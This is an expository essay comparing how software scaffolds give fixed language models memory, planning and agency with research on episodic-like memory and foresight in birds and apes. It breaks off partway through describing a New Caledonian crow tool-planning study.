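# Agency from software around language models compared with foresight in animals

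## What language-model agents, foresight and agency thresholds are

A language-model agent is a computer system that works on a task over many steps by repeatedly calling a language model. It consists of a model and a scaffold. The model is a neural network with fixed weights (the numbers that training adjusts). On each call, it turns input text into output text and then stops. The scaffold is the software around the model. It supplies the input text, carries out the actions that the output specifies, keeps records and starts the next call. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are language-model agents that write and repair computer programs.

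In animals, memory, foresight and motives develop together in one body. A language model gets much of its memory, planning and tools from engineers, who can add or remove them without changing the model's weights. Can a change of software alone move an unchanged model across a threshold of agency, a point at which a system begins to count as an agent or becomes able to do a new kind of task? If so, does the resulting agent have anything like an animal's foresight, or does it reach some of the same results by other means? And are the files and programs it relies on so heavily part of the agent? Animals show what agency looks like when its parts develop together, but they do not show that the parts have to develop that way.

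### What a model does in one call

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a single call to the model behind Codex. Software first converts the prompt, which is all the input text, into tokens, whole numbers that stand for entries in the model's vocabulary. The model uses these to generate new tokens one at a time, and software converts the new tokens back into text. The context window is the maximum number of tokens in one call, counting both input and output.

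A call is a function in the mathematical sense, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues explain in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026):

f(p) → a

Here f is the model, p the prompt and a the answer. Computing a does not change the model's weights, and the model has no other place to keep a record of the exchange. So if a user's second question depends on the first answer, the second prompt must also contain the first question and answer. Chatbots appear to remember a conversation because software resends it with every new message, out of the user's sight.

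Programmers who call Anthropic's Claude models directly have to resend the conversation history themselves, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*. They can also include earlier answers that Claude never gave. The model receives only the prompt, so invented answers reach it in the same way as real ones. Anthropic is testing an option that keeps the conversation on its own servers, instead of the programmer's computer, until five minutes pass without a request. The model's weights still don't store any of the conversation.

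### A failing test repaired in four turns

An agent loop repeats such calls. After each one the scaffold joins the model's output, and the result of any action, to the end of the prompt:

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + aₜ + rₜ

where t counts the calls, r is the result and the plus sign means joining texts. Each old prompt is thus the exact beginning of the next. As Bolin notes, the total amount of text sent grows with the square of the number of calls. If every prompt is longer than the last by the length of the first, ten calls send 55 times that length. OpenAI keeps the cost down by reusing its computation for the part that has not changed, which saves work but gives the model no information that the prompt lacks.

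Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* traces a run on the instruction "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The file auth.ts contains program code, and a test is a short program that checks whether the code behaves as intended. Before the first call to the model, the scaffold combines standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request into a prompt.

In the first turn the model produces a tool call, which is output in a set format that the scaffold carries out as an action. This one names a tool for running commands and gives the command `npm test`. The scaffold, not the model, runs the command, receives a report of three failures and adds it to the conversation. The code hasn't changed. The only new state is the text of the report, in the conversation record that the scaffold keeps.

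The scaffold calls the model a second time with the longer prompt, and the model outputs two requests, one to read auth.ts and one to read its test file. The scaffold fetches both files and appends their contents. The code now exists both on disk and as a copy in the conversation, and the model can work only from the copy.

In the third turn, the model produces an edit to auth.ts and another `npm test` command. The scaffold writes the edit to disk, runs the tests and appends the result to the conversation, showing that all three pass. The repair is stored in the file and the record of how it was made is stored in the conversation, so deleting either one would leave the other intact.

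The fourth output is plain text: "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." It contains no tool call, so the scaffold ends the loop. The scaffold saves the session under an identifier, so the user can later resume it with the full history or split it into two continuations with the same earlier history.

The weights were the same in all four turns, but the outcome depended on settings unrelated to them. Anthropic points out that a limit of two tool-using turns would have stopped this loop before the edit that fixed the bug. When a long task approaches the limit of the context window, the scaffold replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, which may omit early instructions. Anthropic therefore advises users to put lasting rules in a separate file, which the scaffold inserts into every request.

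### Names for the software, and an early example

Engineers have not settled on one word for the software around a language model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the tools and the code that combines them with the model. Van Duijn and colleagues prefer "harness" and define an agent as a language model plus a harness. In *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), scaffolding is the assembly of the agent before the first prompt, and the harness is what runs the agent afterwards. That difference matters to builders, but both parts lie outside the model, so "scaffold" can cover both.

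A much-discussed early case is Generative Agents, which Park and colleagues built in 2023. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes the agents as characters in a simulated town called Smallville, each with a written backstory that included an occupation, relationships and goals. A program recorded what each character observed as sentences in a file called the memory stream. It then called the model GPT-3.5 to score the memories for importance, draw general conclusions from them and write a plan for the day, which also went into the stream. One character, whose backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, went round the town, invited every resident and asked what activities they wanted. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take the sentences in the stream as the best candidates for the character's beliefs and desires, although somebody outside the simulation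 had written the desire for a party.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that builders of agents still use stored memories and plans, but increasingly train planning, tool use, checking and error recovery into the models' weights. It also reports that some builders use one scaffold to direct several models.

### Three meanings of "scaffolding"

Psychologists had the word long before AI engineers did. Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976), in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, used it for the help that an adult gives a child with a task slightly too hard for the child alone. The adult takes over the parts that are out of reach and leaves the rest. Stone (1998), in *The Metaphor of Scaffolding*, stresses that finishing the task was never the whole point. The child was supposed to come away understanding it, and so to need less help the next time.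 (Later writers tied the idea to the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who did not use the term.)

One experiment that Stone reviews shows how psychologists test for this. In 1978 Wood and two colleagues taught 32 three-year-olds to build a puzzle tower from blocks. In one group, the adult adjusted how explicit the help was for each piece according to how the child had managed the previous one. These children later did better on their own than children in three groups whose help was less closely fitted to their progress. The result is ambiguous because the researchers did not measure what the children could do beforehand, but the experiment is still a useful example because it tested the children after the help had stopped.

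An AI scaffold fails that test by design. If it is removed after the four-turn repair, the model is no better at repairing code than it was before. The closest equivalent to a child's progress is the training that Guo and colleagues describe, which builds into the weights behaviour that scaffolds once had to organise. But that training is a separate process, and it produces new weights and therefore, strictly speaking, a different model.

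Philosophers of cognition use the word more broadly, for any feature of the environment that supports thinking. Kim Sterelny, in *Minds* (2010), connects it with niche construction, in which organisms alter their surroundings to suit themselves. People do this with information when they make tools for thinking and gather resources that guide intelligent action. This support need not fade. Sterelny contrasts his view with extended cognition, the view that things outside the body can be parts of a cognitive process, and treats the cases its defenders cite as extreme instances of environmental support. The software around a model is much more like this lasting support than like tutoring. One large difference is that a model does nothing without software to call it, while people can still think without their notebooks, if less well.

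### Foresight and integration

Foresight is acting now for a future situation because the animal or system represents that situation, and not only because the act was rewarded before. This definition excludes plain associative learning, in which stimuli and responses gain value from the rewards that follow them. For example, an animal that hides food where doing so has always been rewarded may not be representing a future meal.

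Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of external reality. Van Duijn and colleagues trace the idea that organisms try out actions on an inner model to this proposal. Edward Tolman reported in 1948 that rats which had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked. This suggests that the rats represent the maze's layout, but it does not show that they act for a future need, since they may want the food now. To test for action for a future need, researchers have studied whether animals save tools and cache food for later use, and the evidence is suggestive but disputed.

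The same doubt applies to the repaired test. The edit in the third turn was a step towards a future in which the tests pass, which the user had described in the request. But developers train models on tasks of this kind, so the model may have responded to the failure report with that edit simply because such edits led to success in training. Behaviour alone can't show whether the model represented the future state. Finding that state encoded inside the model would be evidence that it did, and showing that changing the encoding changes the action would be stronger evidence. Van Duijn and colleagues find that both kinds of evidence are mostly absent for language models acting as agents. A written plan complicates the question further because it clearly represents the future but is outside the model.

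Integration is the degree to which a system's memory, planning, action and motives are shaped together and available together when it acts. A part is externally supplied to the extent that someone can build it separately, attach it, and swap it without altering the rest. The file of lasting rules that Anthropic recommends is a clear example. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, argue that many of the largest gains in agent reliability have come from parts like this while the model stayed the same. They treat the boundary between agent and environment as the designer's choice, whereas no one chose that boundary for a rat.

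However, a system can meet one half of the definition without meeting the other. A language-model agent's memories, plans and tool descriptions are all in its context window, so it may have them available together even though different people made them at different times. Integration and location do not always coincide either. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compares two ways of letting a model use an outside service. In the first, every request includes a description of each operation. In the second, the scaffold relies on what the model learned in training about ordinary command-line programs. The action may be the same in both designs, but the knowledge behind it comes from the scaffold in the first and from the weights in the second.

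### Two kinds of agency threshold

A definitional threshold sets the minimum a system must meet to count as an agent. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) sets three requirements. The system must change its environment in a lasting and observable way. It must pursue goals over several steps and adapt them to circumstances. It must also keep a representation of its environment's state that it updates and carries from one interaction to the next. Only systems that meet all three are placed on Bent's graded scales, such as those for autonomy and goal complexity.

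A bare model fails the requirement about state. The agent that repaired auth.ts arguably meets all three requirements, since it changed a file, worked towards passing tests and drew on a stored conversation. By this standard, adding a scaffold to a fixed model is quite an easy way to meet the threshold, and small changes in settings can reverse the result. An agent limited to reading and searching files, for example, does not change anything. Only the whole system meets the threshold, however. Van Duijn and colleagues make the general point that a capacity missing from a bare model may appear in the system when a harness is added, so any verdict has to specify whether it concerns the model or the system.

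Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on the definition. Guo and colleagues require a closed loop in which the system perceives, acts and adjusts to feedback, which excludes single calls and fixed scripts. Bent describes a stronger notion from the 1990s that involves knowledge, belief, intention and obligation, and it is far from obvious that a loop and a text file provide these. Bent therefore uses the word "agenticness" instead of "agency".

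A capability threshold concerns what a system can achieve, and it has to be found by testing. In the experiments of *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), the same model produced only plans under a weak scaffold but valid, usable data policies under a strong one. Strong scaffolds often contain much of the method, which complicates this apparent threshold. The paper therefore distinguishes an open task, which tests whether the agent can discover a method, from a heavily scaffolded task, which tests whether it can carry out and adapt one it is given. It recommends reporting results at several levels of support, from an open instruction to a fully scripted procedure. An agent that succeeds only near the scripted end has gained an ability, but some of the foresight involved came from whoever wrote the script.

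Comparing finished products seldom shows what the software around a model contributes. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) observes that earlier work on the behaviour of coding agents paired different scaffolds with different models, which makes it impossible to tell whether a difference came from the scaffold or the model. To separate the two, researchers have to hold the model fixed and change only the scaffold.

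## Memory: retrieval stores and animal memory

A memory store is one of the easiest parts of a scaffold to change while keeping the model fixed. The store is a set of files or a database outside the model. The scaffold or the model can copy text from it back into the context window, so an agent can use information that no longer fits in the window or that comes from an earlier session. Zhou and colleagues distinguish four kinds of stored content: the state of the current task, records of earlier runs, general knowledge, and the preferences of particular users.

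Birds that hide food, like agents with a retrieval store, have to keep similar records apart and bring back the right one at the right time. A chickadee hides thousands of seeds in separate places and has to find them again, sometimes after many days. It does this with neurons that also represent the bird's current location, while the agent relies on separate programs.

### How a remark reaches a later answer

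Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, tested agents on a conversation about planning a trip. The user mentions five constraints early on, such as being vegetarian, and in the sixth turn asks the agent to list them. The scaffold shows the model only the last four messages, so by then it can no longer see the constraints. Without a store, the agents recalled none of the five in any of 20 runs. Telling the model that it could see only recent messages made no difference.

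With a store, a constraint has to get through five steps, and it can be lost at any of them. First, the model has to output a tool call that saves it. In one run, the model never saved a constraint about heights, so no later step could recover it.

The store then indexes the entry by attaching data that a later search can use to find it. Many stores attach an embedding, a list of numbers computed from the text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Each entry also gets an identifier. In Khan and Lipizzi's early runs, a bug gave different entries the same identifier, and 47% of what the agents had saved disappeared.

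A search turns the query into an embedding too, and ranks the entries by their similarity to it. This goes wrong when similar wording describes different things, or different wording describes the same thing. In a second task, about security alerts, two alerts that used the same template but described different incidents scored as high as 0.94 for similarity, where identical texts score 1. Two descriptions of the same incident typically scored only 0.58.

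Next, the scaffold copies the best matches into the context window. In the trip task it copied at most eight entries, and several were often rewordings of one constraint, which left no room for other constraints.

Finally, the model has to use the text correctly. *The Library Theorem* (Mainen, 2026) describes runs in which a model reached the right page of a store and then copied the wrong value from it. The text may also be out of date, as Zhou and colleagues point out, and a model that follows it will then get the answer wrong. They care less about how much a store holds than about whether it gives the model the relevant history when a decision depends on it.

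### The Library Theorem

Mainen's theorem concerns the cost of searching. It treats the store as N pages, each small enough to fit in the context window, and counts how many pages the model has to read to find one item. If nothing indicates which page holds the item, it is equally likely to be the first page read, the second, or any other up to the last. The average is therefore (1 + 2 + … + N) / N, which simplifies to:

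(N + 1) / 2

An index replaces this scan with a series of choices. Each index page divides the remaining pages into b groups and shows which group to look in, so every read cuts the number of candidates by a factor of b. The number b is called the branching factor. Finding the item then takes at most

⌈log_b N⌉ + 1

reads, where the brackets mean rounding up and the extra read is the page itself. For 1,000 pages and a branching factor of 10, the first index page narrows the search to 100 pages, the second to 10 and the third to one. The model then reads that page, making four reads in all. Without the index, it would need 500.5 on average.

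The branching factor, b, depends on how many index entries fit into one context window. If a window holds 100,000 tokens and each entry takes 20, b is 5,000, so one index page can cover the whole store of 1,000 pages.

The gap widens when an agent adds to its store as it works. If the store gains one page and the agent looks up one item at every step, the formulas give an average total of 250,750 reads over 1,000 steps without an index and at most 3,889 with one. These totals exclude the work of keeping the index up to date.

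Database designers have used the same mathematics since the 1970s. Mainen's contribution is to apply it to the context window. It assumes that somebody has built a correct index and that the model will follow it, and these assumptions matter more for agents than for databases.

### Testing whether models follow an index

Mainen tested the theorem on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now fairly old model, which had to find the value matching a given key in a store with ten items per page. The keys were random numbers and the values random letters, so the model could not have learned the answers in training. The pages were in random order, in sorted order, or in sorted order with a table of contents. As a control, Mainen shuffled the table of contents so it pointed to the wrong pages. The table below gives the median number of pages read, followed by the share of correct answers.

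| Items | Random order | Sorted, no index | Correct index | Shuffled index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3, 100% | 4, 100% | 1, 100% | 3, 94% |
| 100 | 6, 100% | 5, 100% | 1, 100% | 6, 88% |
| 200 | 9, 98% | 7, 100% | 1, 94% | 11, 74% |
| 500 | 21, 94% | 21, 97% | 1, 94% | 15.5, 58% |

With 500 items, the model was 94% accurate with a correct index and 58% accurate in the control, where the index was shuffled, so it was acting on what the index contained. The shuffled index was also worse than none, since the model got 94% right without an index by reading through pages in random order.

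The one-page figure slightly understates how much is read with the index, because it leaves out the table of contents, which gets longer as the store grows. Even with everything counted, a lookup among 2,000 items took a median of 5,950 tokens with the index, compared with 913,983 without it.

A better model can make up for part of what the scaffold lacks. A model can search sorted pages by repeatedly halving the range, but GPT-4o-mini lost track of the range in larger stores and read 21 pages when there were 500 items. The newer GPT-5.4 read only five, and with an index both models read one.

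The model did much worse when Mainen replaced the random strings with encyclopaedia entries, whose content it had almost certainly seen in training. This version used a two-level index, in which one table of contents leads to another. With 200 items, accuracy fell to 27%. In 22 of the 30 trials, the model used up its allowance of 100,000 tokens, and the median number of pages read was zero. It kept producing plausible answers from its weights instead of fetching the page.

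Mainen blames the familiarity of the content, because the same two-level index worked perfectly for a list of numbers. But the model correctly answered every question about the same 200 encyclopaedia entries when the index had only one level, so familiar content seems to have caused trouble mainly when the procedure was also longer. The experiments with GPT-5.4 used only random strings, so they don't show whether newer models have the same problem with familiar content.

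Mainen recommends that language models build indexes, which requires understanding the content, and that ordinary programs use those indexes to look things up. An ordinary program can't skip the lookup and answer from memory.

### Many writes, one read

Khan and Lipizzi's agents had a store that responded in about a ten-thousandth of a second, far faster than a database reached over a network. Across 20 runs with four models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the agents wrote 244 entries, and each run ended with 7 to 17 entries in the store. They read the store once per run, when the user asked for the list. They recalled an average of 3.6 to 4.8 of the five constraints, depending on the model.

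The store still held everything the model had saved. In every run, the final answer contained exactly the constraints in the entries that the single search returned. Duplicate entries, up to four copies for one constraint, had displaced the missing constraints from the search results. The short context window made duplicates more likely, because the model saved constraints again after its earlier saves had dropped out of context.

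The researchers then added a check to the scaffold without changing the model or its instructions. Before each save, the check searched for the most similar existing entry and dropped the new one if the two were close enough. The model got the reply "saved" either way. The check blocked 109 duplicates without rejecting any new constraint, and 18 of 20 new runs recalled all five.

The model made its single search under an instruction to search when the user asked for earlier information, so the search is not evidence of what models tend to do. The experiment does show, however, that a fast store is of little use if nothing prompts the agent to consult it.

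In the security task, the scaffold automatically searched the store for an earlier investigation of the same incident before the agent investigated an alert. With the fast store, the agents repeated none of the 12 duplicate investigations. When the researchers added a delay of 110 milliseconds to each search but allowed only 100 milliseconds of searching per turn, no search could take place, and the agents repeated 7.2 on average. This result follows largely from the delay being longer than the time limit, but it illustrates how a setting outside the model can make a memory unavailable without deleting it.

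An agent can also do a task this small without a store. When told to restate every constraint at the end of each reply, the models scored five out of five in all 20 runs. But in a 25-turn version, restating cost 23–58% more than having no memory, while the store with the duplicate check cost at most 26% more.

### What scrub jays remember about their caches

Episodic memory is memory of particular events in one's own past, as opposed to general knowledge. In people it involves consciously recalling the event, but researchers cannot check whether an animal that does not speak does this. They therefore use the term "episodic-like memory" for an animal's memory of what happened, where and when, whether or not the animal recalls it consciously.

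Clayton and Dickinson introduced the term "episodic-like memory" and devised the best-known test for it in *Episodic-like memory during cache recovery by scrub jays* (1998). Scrub jays prefer wax worms (moth larvae) to peanuts, but the worms go bad. In preliminary trials, one group of jays learned that worms were still fresh four hours after caching but had decayed after 124 hours.

On each later trial, a jay cached one food in one half of a sand-filled tray. After 120 hours it cached the other food in the other half, and four hours after that it could search both halves. The worms had therefore been cached for either 4 or 124 hours, depending on which food came first. Every trial used a new tray with a distinctive surround of Lego bricks, so the birds could not rely on a habit of searching in one place. For the final tests, the researchers removed all the food and put in fresh sand, so the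 birds could not use sight or smell to guide their search.

When the worms would have been fresh, four of the five jays looked first where they had hidden worms. When the worms would have decayed, all five looked first where they had hidden peanuts. A second group had always found fresh worms, because the researchers secretly replaced the old ones. These birds went to the worm side first after both intervals, so the first group's switch to peanuts was not just a result of forgetting worms faster than peanuts.

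The groups were small, partly because some birds did not store both foods, but *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays* reports a further experiment that replicated the findings and addressed alternative explanations. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (Davies and Clayton, 2024) describes later work that extended the original result. Jays could tell apart two caching events with the same food and place but different times. They could also combine their memory of a cache with general information they learned only afterwards, which suggests that they had stored facts about the cache and not just a decision about where to look.

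### Is episodic-like memory episodic?

A simple program with a stored file could pass much of the jays' test. If an agent's store contained the line "worms, left side, Monday 9:00" and another entry recorded how long worms stay fresh, the program could choose the correct side. So remembering what, where and when does not require reliving the event.

Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, argues that knowing what, where and when is neither sufficient nor necessary for episodic memory. A person may know that the Declaration of Independence was signed in Philadelphia on July 4, 1776 without having any memory of the event, or may vividly remember meeting someone but not when or where. Zentall also worries that an animal that has learned from training which details will matter can update its knowledge as things happen, and need not think back to the event.

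Zentall prefers to ask animals an unexpected question about something they had no reason to memorise. In one experiment, pigeons first learned to choose a red light if they had just pecked and a green one if they had not. In a separate task, they saw a yellow light that always came before food. Pigeons tend to peck at such a light even though pecking earns them nothing. When the red and green lights then appeared unexpectedly, the pigeons tended to choose the colour that matched what they had done. On more than 71% of trials in a later experiment, pigeons correctly reported which side they had pecked, although the side had been irrelevant to their task.

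These experiments deal well with the problem of training, but the question came almost immediately after the event, so a brief memory trace of the last action may have been enough to answer it.

Davies and Clayton find the evidence mixed. Animals can form these memories from a single event. Human episodic memory depends on a brain region called the hippocampus, and damage to it impairs these memories in rodents. However, most experiments involve finding food, while people remember all kinds of events. The bird hippocampus also seems to lack some of the inputs that the mammalian one receives, and cuttlefish, which have no hippocampus, pass versions of the test. Different species may therefore produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms.

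### Barcodes in the chickadee hippocampus

Brain recordings show more directly how a bird tells its caches apart. In *Barcoding of episodic memories in the hippocampus of a food-caching bird*, Chettih, Mackevicius and colleagues (2024) recorded neurons in black-capped chickadees as the birds hid and recovered sunflower seeds. The arena was 76 centimetres square and had 128 hiding places, each under a rubber flap.

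Many neurons in the hippocampus are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular location. Neighbouring locations produce similar patterns of firing, which is useful for navigation but makes it hard to distinguish a seed from one hidden five centimetres away. The researchers found a second kind of pattern, which they called a barcode, that appeared briefly whenever a bird cached a seed. Most of the neurons that excite others went quiet, and a few fired in strong bursts. Which neurons fired did not appear to depend on their preferred locations, and the barcodes for adjacent sites were unrelated.

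A barcode seems to represent a caching event, not just a place. Two caches at the same site had somewhat different barcodes, and the difference grew with the number of other caches made there in between. When the bird recovered a seed, its hippocampus reactivated the barcode from when it hid that seed more strongly than the barcodes from other caches at the same site. This was still true after 45 minutes.

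Chettih and colleagues compare barcodes to hash codes, which computer programs use to give each piece of data its own label. A good hash code gives very different labels to similar data. An embedding gives similar data similar codes, which is why the search in Khan and Lipizzi's security task scored alerts about different incidents as similar. The chickadee's hippocampus has both kinds of code at once, one that preserves similarity between places and one that separates events.

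*Barcode activity in a recurrent network model of the hippocampus* (Fang, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026) uses a computer simulation to suggest how place activity and barcodes might work together. Random connections among simulated neurons scramble information about location into a barcode. The network then strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, which ties the barcode to the place and to the presence of a seed. When the simulated bird returns, the location alone brings back the whole pattern. The barcodes also reduce interference between memories of nearby sites. The simulation shows that this mechanism could work and reproduces several features of the recordings, but it can't establish that real chickadees use it.

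Barcodes are an index only in a loose sense. Mainen's index is a separate list that leads step by step to a page, whereas in the chickadee the same neurons take part in both the barcode and what it labels. There is no evidence that a chickadee searches through its barcodes one by one, so the formulas for page reads do not apply.

### What sets off retrieval

In the agents described above, retrieval began either because the user's request matched an instruction or because the scaffold searched before every action. For a chickadee, the cue may be the hiding place. Smulders and Cheng (2025), in *What is the nature of cache memory in Parids?*, note that the barcodes reappeared only after the bird arrived at a site. The bird may therefore not remember a cache until it gets there. They call this cued recall, as opposed to free recall, which does not need the place as a prompt.

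This would suit a bird that hides food where it usually forages, since it will come across many of its caches anyway. The landscape would then serve some of the purpose that a search query serves for an agent. But the evidence is incomplete, because Chettih and colleagues averaged their recordings over many retrievals, lined up by the moment of arrival, and so could have missed earlier reactivations at varying times. The hiding places were also about five centimetres apart, while wild marsh tits space theirs at least two metres apart.

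In *Hoarding titmice predominantly use Familiarity, and not Recollection, when remembering cache locations*, Smulders, Douglas and colleagues (2023) had earlier concluded that coal tits rely mostly on familiarity, a sense of having met a site before without details of the occasion. Familiarity alone cannot easily explain barcodes that match a seed's recovery to the occasion when the bird hid it. Smulders and Cheng think cued recall could explain both sets of results.

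A chickadee may be able to start recalling a cache by looking at the site, without landing there. Payne and Aronov (2025), in *Remote activation of place codes by gaze in a highly visual animal*, found that many chickadee place cells also fire when the bird looks at their preferred location from a distance. The link to cache recall remains a conjecture, because the birds in this experiment were looking for a light that signalled food and had not hidden any.

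### What gets stored, and what storing changes

In the trip task, the researchers instructed the model to save every lasting fact. The model's outputs determined which facts counted as lasting, and the duplicate check determined which of them were new. People had therefore largely decided what was worth keeping before the conversation began. In a chickadee, the barcode occurs when the bird caches food, apparently without any separate decision to record it. The pigeons likewise retained details that had no use at the time.

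If an agent's scaffold saves everything, the log preserves details that nobody expected to need, but it is harder to search. It is unclear whether animals' memories evolved to strike a particular balance between keeping details and finding them easily. In *Why might animals remember?*, Boyle and Brown (2024) list finding cached food, learning from single events and imagining the future among the possible functions of episodic memory, and conclude that researchers have not firmly established any of them.

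Agents and birds differ more sharply in whether storing a memory changes the system that remembers. Saving an entry changes an agent's store but not its model, so a user can restore the earlier agent by deleting the entry and starting a new session. In Fang and colleagues' simulation, storing a memory changes connections among the neurons that also represent location, so nobody could remove it as cleanly.

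However, Chettih and colleagues found no shift in the place cells' preferred locations after caching. It is also unclear whether recalling a cache alters the bird's memory of it. People partly reconstruct an event each time they recall it, often at the expense of accuracy, and Davies and Clayton think that jays and rats may do so too. But Smulders and Cheng see no sign that looking under a flap without taking the seed refreshed chickadees' memory of it.

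Some newer scaffolds change with use. Zhou and colleagues describe agents that merge or forget old entries and adjust their search methods according to how well earlier searches worked. Remembering therefore affects how the agent remembers later, but the model's weights stay the same, and an engineer can undo the change by restoring an earlier copy of the store and its settings.

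## Foresight in animals: saved tools, cached food and rival explanations

An animal can use a memory to find food now without representing the future. To test for foresight, researchers let an animal prepare for a situation it cannot yet see, then try to rule out that it is only repeating something that earned a reward before. They have found it fairly easy to get animals to prepare, including apes, ravens, crows and jays, but much harder to rule out learning from past rewards.

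The basic design goes back to Wolfgang Köhler, a psychologist who studied chimpanzees. According to *Great apes can defer exchange* (Osvath and Persson, 2013), he suggested putting a reward in one room and the means of getting it in another, then letting the animal into the rooms at different times. Most later experiments with tools follow this plan. In such an experiment, which psychologists call a spoon test, the animal has to pick a tool now for a problem it will meet later.

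### Apes and ravens that save tools

In 2006 Mulcahy and Call gave a spoon test to orangutans and bonobos. They first trained the apes to get food by putting a tube into an apparatus or by using a hook to reach a bottle. On each test trial, an ape could not get at the apparatus but could choose from one working tool and three useless objects. It then went to a waiting room while the researchers cleared away whatever it had left behind. When it returned, it could get the food only if it had taken the working tool with it and brought it back.

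Kabadayi and Osvath ran a similar test with ravens in 2017. The ravens learned to drop a stone into a box for food and to trade a bottle-cap token with a person for food. They also spent time with the useless objects beforehand and could learn that these brought no food. In two of the four experiments, the ravens could also choose a small piece of food to eat at once.

*What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) describes the procedures of both studies. The table lists their main tests in the order the researchers ran them.

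| Animals | Object needed | Trials | Delay before use | Small food reward on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apes | Tube | 16 | 1 hour | No |
| Apes | Tube | 12 | 14 hours | No |
| Apes | Hook | 16 | 1 hour | No |
| Ravens | Stone; token | 14; 36 | 15 minutes | No |
| Ravens | Stone; token | 14; 14 | 15 minutes | Yes |
| Ravens | Stone; token | 6; 6 | 17 hours | No |
| Ravens | Stone; token | 14; 14 | None | Yes |

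An animal choosing at random would pick the working object 25% of the time, or 20% when the small reward was also an option. The apes and ravens both did better than chance, and the ravens were close to perfect in their last two experiments.

Mulcahy and Call also tried to rule out simple learning. In a fourth experiment, apes new to the study got a reward for bringing the hook back, without having to use it. If the apes in the earlier experiments had merely linked the hook with food, these apes should have learned to bring it too. They did so in only 2 of 16 trials, and Mulcahy and Call concluded that the earlier apes had been planning. Lind points out that the new apes never used the hook to get the food, which made the link between the two less clear, so poor learning could also explain the result.

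### How a tool gains value of its own

It may seem that associative learning could not make an animal pick up a tool that earns nothing for 14 hours. Lind's model shows how it could. The model describes behaviour as a series of steps in which the animal perceives a stimulus S, performs a behaviour B and then perceives a new stimulus S′. It has two kinds of memory. One, v(S→B), is the estimated value of doing B on perceiving S. The other, w(S), is the value that the stimulus itself has acquired. Each stimulus also has an inborn value, u, which is high for food and zero for a stone. After every step, both memories change:

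Δv(S→B) = α_v [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

Δw(S) = α_w [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Δ means "change in", and α_v and α_w set the speed of learning. The bracket in each equation is the difference between the value of what came next and the value stored so far, so each update moves the stored value a fraction of the way towards what the animal has just experienced.

Suppose food is worth 6, both learning rates are 0.2 (the figures in Lind's simulations) and the tool and apparatus start with no learned value. On the first training trial, picking up the tool leads to the apparatus, which is worth nothing yet, so the tool gains nothing. Using the tool on the apparatus leads to food, so the apparatus's value rises to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. On the second trial, the tool leads to an apparatus worth 1.2, so the tool's value rises to 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. On the third, it reaches 0.62. With enough trials, the tool becomes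 worth nearly as much as the food.

Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement. Animal trainers rely on it when they sound a clicker before each treat, until the animal will work for the click alone. In the model these values are long-term memories, so a delay of one night does not erase them.

The model then chooses between behaviours at random, favouring those with higher values. The probability of each is proportional to exp(βv), where v is its value and a larger β means less exploration. The simulations use β = 1. If picking up the tool has reached a value of 6, while the small reward has a value of 2 and three useless objects each have a value of 0, the model picks the tool about 97% of the time. In the model, the animal passes up food it could eat now because the tool has the higher value, which looks like self-control even though nothing in the calculation represents a future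 meal.

Lind ran 500 simulated animals through each procedure. They chose the working object more often than chance would allow, and the simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes, as the real ones had. In the model, this difference arose because the ravens had more training and had learned that the other objects were worthless. The simulations also reproduced the ravens' refusal of the small reward, their dip in performance when that reward was first offered, and their nearly perfect scores when the delay was removed. A simpler model without w could reproduce none of these results, because in it a behaviour gains value only when a reward follows immediately.

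The fit was not perfect, since real ravens did better with the stone than simulated ones, and real apes did worse in the fourth experiment. Lind concludes only that nobody can rule out associative learning as an explanation of these two studies. That is still a serious problem for the studies, particularly because the animals kept earning rewards for correct choices during the tests and so could go on learning.

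One result that is hard to explain with the model is a failure by chimpanzees. In 2008 Dufour and Sterck trained chimpanzees to exchange an object for food, and confirmed that they understood what it was for. When the chimpanzees had to collect the object and exchange it an hour later, they failed, although they passed a spoon test with a tool. Osvath and Persson argue that if learned value were enough, the chimpanzees should have collected such a heavily rewarded object anyway.

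Osvath and Persson then tried a similar task with two chimpanzees and two orangutans, using a strip of metal and a delay of 15 minutes. When the apes could choose only one of four objects, one chimpanzee, Manda, selected the strip and later exchanged it in 9 of 13 trials, and one orangutan, Naong, did so in 11 of 13. The second chimpanzee succeeded in a version with a free choice of objects. The other orangutan usually chose the strip, but Naong took it from her every time. These apes regularly traded objects with their keepers, which may be why they succeeded. Osvath and Persson acknowledge that the apes may have learned to pick up the strip and to hand it over as two separate habits, so their success is as inconclusive about planning as the earlier failure.

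### Choosing a tool for a particular task

The usual spoon test is weak because only one of the objects on offer has ever been much use. A better test would offer several useful tools and vary which one the animal will need. In a 2018 experiment of this kind, children under five chose at chance between two attractive objects, even though they could remember which problem they had seen. They would probably have passed an easier test in which only the correct object was attractive.

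In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) gave crows the harder test. The team, which included researchers who had disagreed about earlier results, registered its study plan in advance. It trained nine crows to use a stick to get meat out of a tube, a stone to collapse a platform in a box, and a hook to operate a food dispenser. Three did not learn to use the tools well enough to continue.

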